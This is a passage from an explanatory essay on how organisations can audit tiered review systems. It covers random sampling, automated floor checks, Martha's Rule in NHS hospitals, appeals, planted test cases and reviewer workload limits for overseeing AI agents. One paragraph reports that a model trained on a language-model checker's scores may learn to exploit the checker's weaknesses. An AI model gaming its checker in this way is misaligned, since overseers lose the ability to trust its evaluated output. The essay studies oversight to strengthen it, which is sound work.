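If each check takes 23 minutes, the same as a high-tier review in the example, 600 checks take 230 hours, or 6% of all review time. They would find about three misplaced cases and directly prevent about 24 units of harm, but taking those hours evenly from high-tier reviews would add about 740 units.

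The sample is worth that much only if it shows where the sorting goes wrong. It would be worthwhile if it led to a change that moved about 220 of the 4,950 misplaced cases into the right tier without also moving many minor cases to a higher tier.

Three cases are too few to reveal a pattern, but an organisation can find more by sampling heavily from groups that its software is likely to misclassify. Suppose short messages make up a tenth of the low tier but contain half of the misplaced cases. If reviewers use half of their 600 checks on short messages, they should find about eight misplaced cases instead of three.

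To estimate the overall rate, the organisation must then weight the results, as the IRS does with its random audits. Each short message in the sample represents 330 cases, and each other message represents 2,970. If reviewers find seven misplaced cases among the short messages and one among the others, the estimate is 7 × 330 + 2,970, or 5,280 cases. In this example, weighting the sample does not make the overall estimate less precise. But the organisation may have guessed wrong about which groups its software misjudges, so it should keep sampling the other groups too, including cases where the software was confident.

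### A minimum check for every case

A floor, meaning a minimum check on every case, is expensive when people carry it out. The MASAI trial could have at least one radiologist read every scan, but few organisations could have a person review each of a million minor decisions. An automated check can serve as the floor if it costs little per case and raises few false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 990,000 cases in the low tier, reviewers get 9,900 extra cases, about as many as the 10,000 in the high tier.

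The check also has to catch the sorting software's errors. Suppose the software and the automated check each miss 29% of serious cases. If their errors are independent, about 8% of serious cases get past both. If they miss the same cases, 29% still get through, and the check the organisation paid for provides reassurance but no extra protection.

An experiment with scientific papers produced a result between those extremes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all together found 93. A different system can therefore catch many errors that the first one misses, but combining systems also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

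In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A tenant's message that doesn't mention a child's asthma has the same problem, and a second program reading it is unlikely to notice what is missing.

Reid and colleagues warn that when one language model checks another, the checker may lean towards agreeing with the model it checks. If developers train that model on the checker's scores, it may also learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses.

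A floor is more useful when it adds information the first system lacked. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 had at least two references that AI had probably made up. Human reviewers had approved all of these papers. A program that looked up each reference in a database could catch many of the made-up ones without judging the paper. The housing association could similarly ask everyone who reports damp whether anyone in the home has a lung condition. The question takes the tenant a few seconds to answer, and the answer doesn't depend on how the software read the original message.

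### Martha's Rule

The people affected by a decision often know something that the sorting missed. Martha's Rule now gives them a formal way to say so in England's hospitals. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021 at age 13. Her family had warned staff that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

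Under the rule, patients, families and staff can call for an urgent review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. Staff must also ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. The scheme began at 143 hospital sites in May 2024, and the NHS started extending it to all acute hospitals in August 2025.

People made more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in the last month, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* gives a breakdown of the first 13,481.

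| Caller | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward. Another 1,930 led to another change in treatment, such as new drugs, fluids or tests. Together, these two groups make up about 19% of all calls. Many of the other calls also uncovered problems, including delayed tests and mistakes with medication.

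Hospitals already sort ward patients with an early warning score, which staff calculate from measurements such as heart rate and temperature. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls made between June 2025 and March 2026. In 1,816 of these (81%), the score was too low to trigger a review. Yet 69% of those 1,816 calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment.

These figures are good evidence that patients, families and staff can spot serious cases that a reasonable scoring system has left in its low tier. They don't show that the score misses 81% of deteriorating patients. Families have less reason to call when a high score has already brought a team to the bedside, so the calls overrepresent patients with low scores. Some of the changes in treatment might also have happened without a call.

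The scheme has needed few extra resources so far. In March 2026 hospitals in England received about one call for every 1,300 admissions, although some wards had not yet started the scheme. Healthcare Today reports that a pilot in emergency departments at seven hospital trusts received 69 calls in about six months and needed no extra clinical staff. The NHS plans to extend the scheme to all emergency departments by March 2028, which could help patients whose urgency triage nurses have underrated.

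A safeguard may take up more staff time as more people learn about it. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous critical care outreach nurse describes a similar local scheme that for years got between five and ten calls a month. Greater awareness has since brought more calls about complaints and waiting times. If the same nurses also respond to the sickest patients on the wards, these calls take time away from those high-tier cases.

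Nobody has yet shown that Martha's Rule saves lives overall. According to NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation*, it is still unclear whether the rule reduces deterioration across all groups of patients, and researchers have begun a large study to find out.

### Who does not call

A helpline depends on people knowing about it and being willing to use it. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that 32% of 2,047 people surveyed in September 2025 had heard of Martha's Rule. People with a higher education were four times as likely as others to know about it. In a small survey by Healthwatch Swindon, *Martha's Rule*, 65% of 115 respondents said they would feel comfortable using it.

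An interim evaluation at three hospitals found barriers for isolated people, young people without a guardian, older people, ethnic minorities, and people with disabilities, poor literacy or language difficulties. Families and carers make 72% of the calls, so a patient without visitors lacks the people most likely to call for help. Of 323 deterioration calls about patients aged 18 or under, 280 came from families, 43 from staff and none from the patients themselves.

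The call records give more encouraging results for poorer patients. Patients from the most deprived fifth of areas account for 25.8% of deterioration calls and 21.3% of hospital care episodes, while those from the least deprived fifth account for 14.5% of calls and 18.2% of episodes. But poorer patients may also deteriorate more often. If they needed twice as many urgent reviews per episode as the least deprived patients, they would still be getting too few.

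Children under 16 account for a smaller share of deterioration calls than of care episodes (6.7% compared with 9.2%). So do patients outside the White, Asian, Black and Mixed ethnic categories (2.0% compared with 2.9%). Children may deteriorate less often, or staff may watch them more closely. Some patients from ethnic minorities may not call because staff have dismissed them before and they expect no better from a helpline. The NHS Race and Health Observatory's *Worries and Concerns Briefing* (2025) cites evidence that poor communication and experiences of being dismissed contribute to ethnic health inequalities.

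To settle these questions, researchers would need to take a random sample of patients who deteriorated and find out how often the patient or a relative was worried but did not call. Comparing calls with admissions can't provide this information.

The daily question is a partial remedy because staff ask it whether or not a patient would have spoken up. It prompted 448 deterioration calls between June 2025 and March 2026, and 80% of them led to a transfer or a change in treatment. The housing association could do the same by texting tenants two weeks after each report of damp to ask whether the patch has grown. This would identify the cases that are getting worse, whereas a cap on waiting times moves up every old case. It would still miss tenants who do not reply, so the association should phone some of them.

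### Appeals and complaints

A low number of complaints is weak evidence that a low tier is safe, though organisations sometimes rely on it. Few people complain even when something has gone wrong, as the 1% reporting rate that Béjar described at Instagram suggests, and they have less reason to complain when they have less to lose. A tenant will spend an hour on hold about a broken boiler but perhaps not about a damp patch. Complaints therefore understate errors most in the tier that gets the least review.

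Appeals are similarly hard to interpret, as the conflicting reversal rates in *Mathews v. Eldridge* showed. Suppose software makes 10,000 minor decisions, 100 people appeal and 60 of them win. Based on the appeals alone, the number of wrong decisions could be anywhere from 60, if all the unappealed decisions were correct, to 9,960, if all of them were wrong.

Reviewing a random sample of the 9,900 decisions that nobody appealed would narrow this down. If reviewers checked 300 and found six wrong, the best estimate would be about 200 wrong decisions among the 9,900, with a plausible range of 70 to 430. On the best estimate, appeals would be correcting a little under a quarter of all errors. The organisation could repeat the calculation for different groups of people to find out which groups are affected by errors that go unappealed.

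It should do this before using complaints to assign reviewers. Otherwise it will send reviewers to people who complain readily and learn even less about everyone else.

An appeal also needs to reach someone who can judge the case differently. Martha's Rule lets staff ask a different team for a review. If the software that made a decision also handles the appeal, it may well repeat any mistake it made.

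### Planted test cases

An organisation can also plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues recommend this for people who approve AI agents' actions. The organisation mixes made-up failures, or replays of past near misses, with the real requests. For past cases, experts first work out the right answer with plenty of time, and the organisation compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload. Reid and colleagues also suggest sampling completed tasks and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened and where someone could have stepped in.

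Researchers have used planted errors mainly to measure oversight rather than improve it, as in Anthropic's study with paid testers. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors.

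Even when the experts noticed a problem, they often did nothing about it. They changed their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right. A test that measures only whether reviewers notice errors could therefore overstate how well they protect people.

Planted cases might also help train reviewers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a coding agent, participants did better in the second round of tasks than in the first. They targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better, without checking more often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 36 people given the same task, who were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks. Feedback on planted defects could show reviewers which of their checks are useless, though this practice may not carry over to errors that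 nobody has thought to plant.

Tests of reviewers don't cover cases that no reviewer sees. To test the sorting, the organisation has to plant cases at the start of the process. The housing association could send its software 200 invented messages about damp in the bedroom of a child with asthma, some of them short or badly spelled, and count how many end up in the low tier. This would take little of the inspectors' time. But it would test only the dangers that the association had thought of, and a good result would not show how the software handles messages from tenants who never mention the asthma.

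### Limits on reviewers' workload

Workload limits are meant to stop reviewers from approving everything out of fatigue or habit. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum for each reviewer and risk tier, and tracking signs of overload such as approvals per hour, time spent per case and the share of planted errors caught. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

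Overloaded reviewers may become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who reviewed code written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rates changed by at least five percentage points, the rate rose for 65% and fell for 35%. Better code could explain some of the rise, but the reviewers' comments suggested that they were also putting in less effort. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals.

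People who get too many requests may also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 reports, part of the problem was that the approval request did not make clear what the action would do, which limiting the number of requests would not fix.

Counting cases is also a crude way to measure workload. *Flow-by-Flow* compares a patent application with three claims and a ten-page description to one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty references. Under a limit of ten applications a day, the work could be easy or impossible, and reviewers who can choose their cases would have a reason to take the short ones.

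A direct test would randomly assign reviewers different daily limits and compare how many planted errors they catch. The testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, which suggests that a limit could help, but the study did not assign them different numbers of prompts. Most other evidence is further from real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research in the field as mostly conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the studies it relies on predate agents that work for long periods.

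Making each review quicker can also reduce the load. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An organisation could use the time saved to review more cases, but it should not take its reviewers' confidence as a sign that they are missing fewer errors.

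### Paying for the safeguards

Every safeguard takes time from serious cases or adds to the total cost. In the worked example, an hour taken from high-tier reviews adds about 3 units of harm, so an hour spent on a safeguard has to prevent more than that, now or later. If handling a call from a worried tenant takes 23 minutes, a helpline prevents as much harm as it adds when about one call in 80 lets reviewers correct a serious error. A random check of the low tier would find such an error about once in 4,000 cases. Helplines are therefore a much better way to catch individual errors, but random checks are still useful because they can find errors nobody calls about.

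Hiring more reviewers does not avoid the comparison, because they could review serious cases too, where each of the first extra hours would also prevent about 3 units of harm. If the organisation instead limits workload without adding staff, and responds to overload by pausing low-priority work, as Reid and colleagues allow, people in the low tier wait longer so that reviewers can concentrate on everyone else.

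An organisation may free some of the hours it needs by choosing its software carefully. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, presumably because the second was better at flagging answers that were likely to be wrong. The difference is 96 reviews per 1,000 cases, far more than a random sample of the low tier would need.
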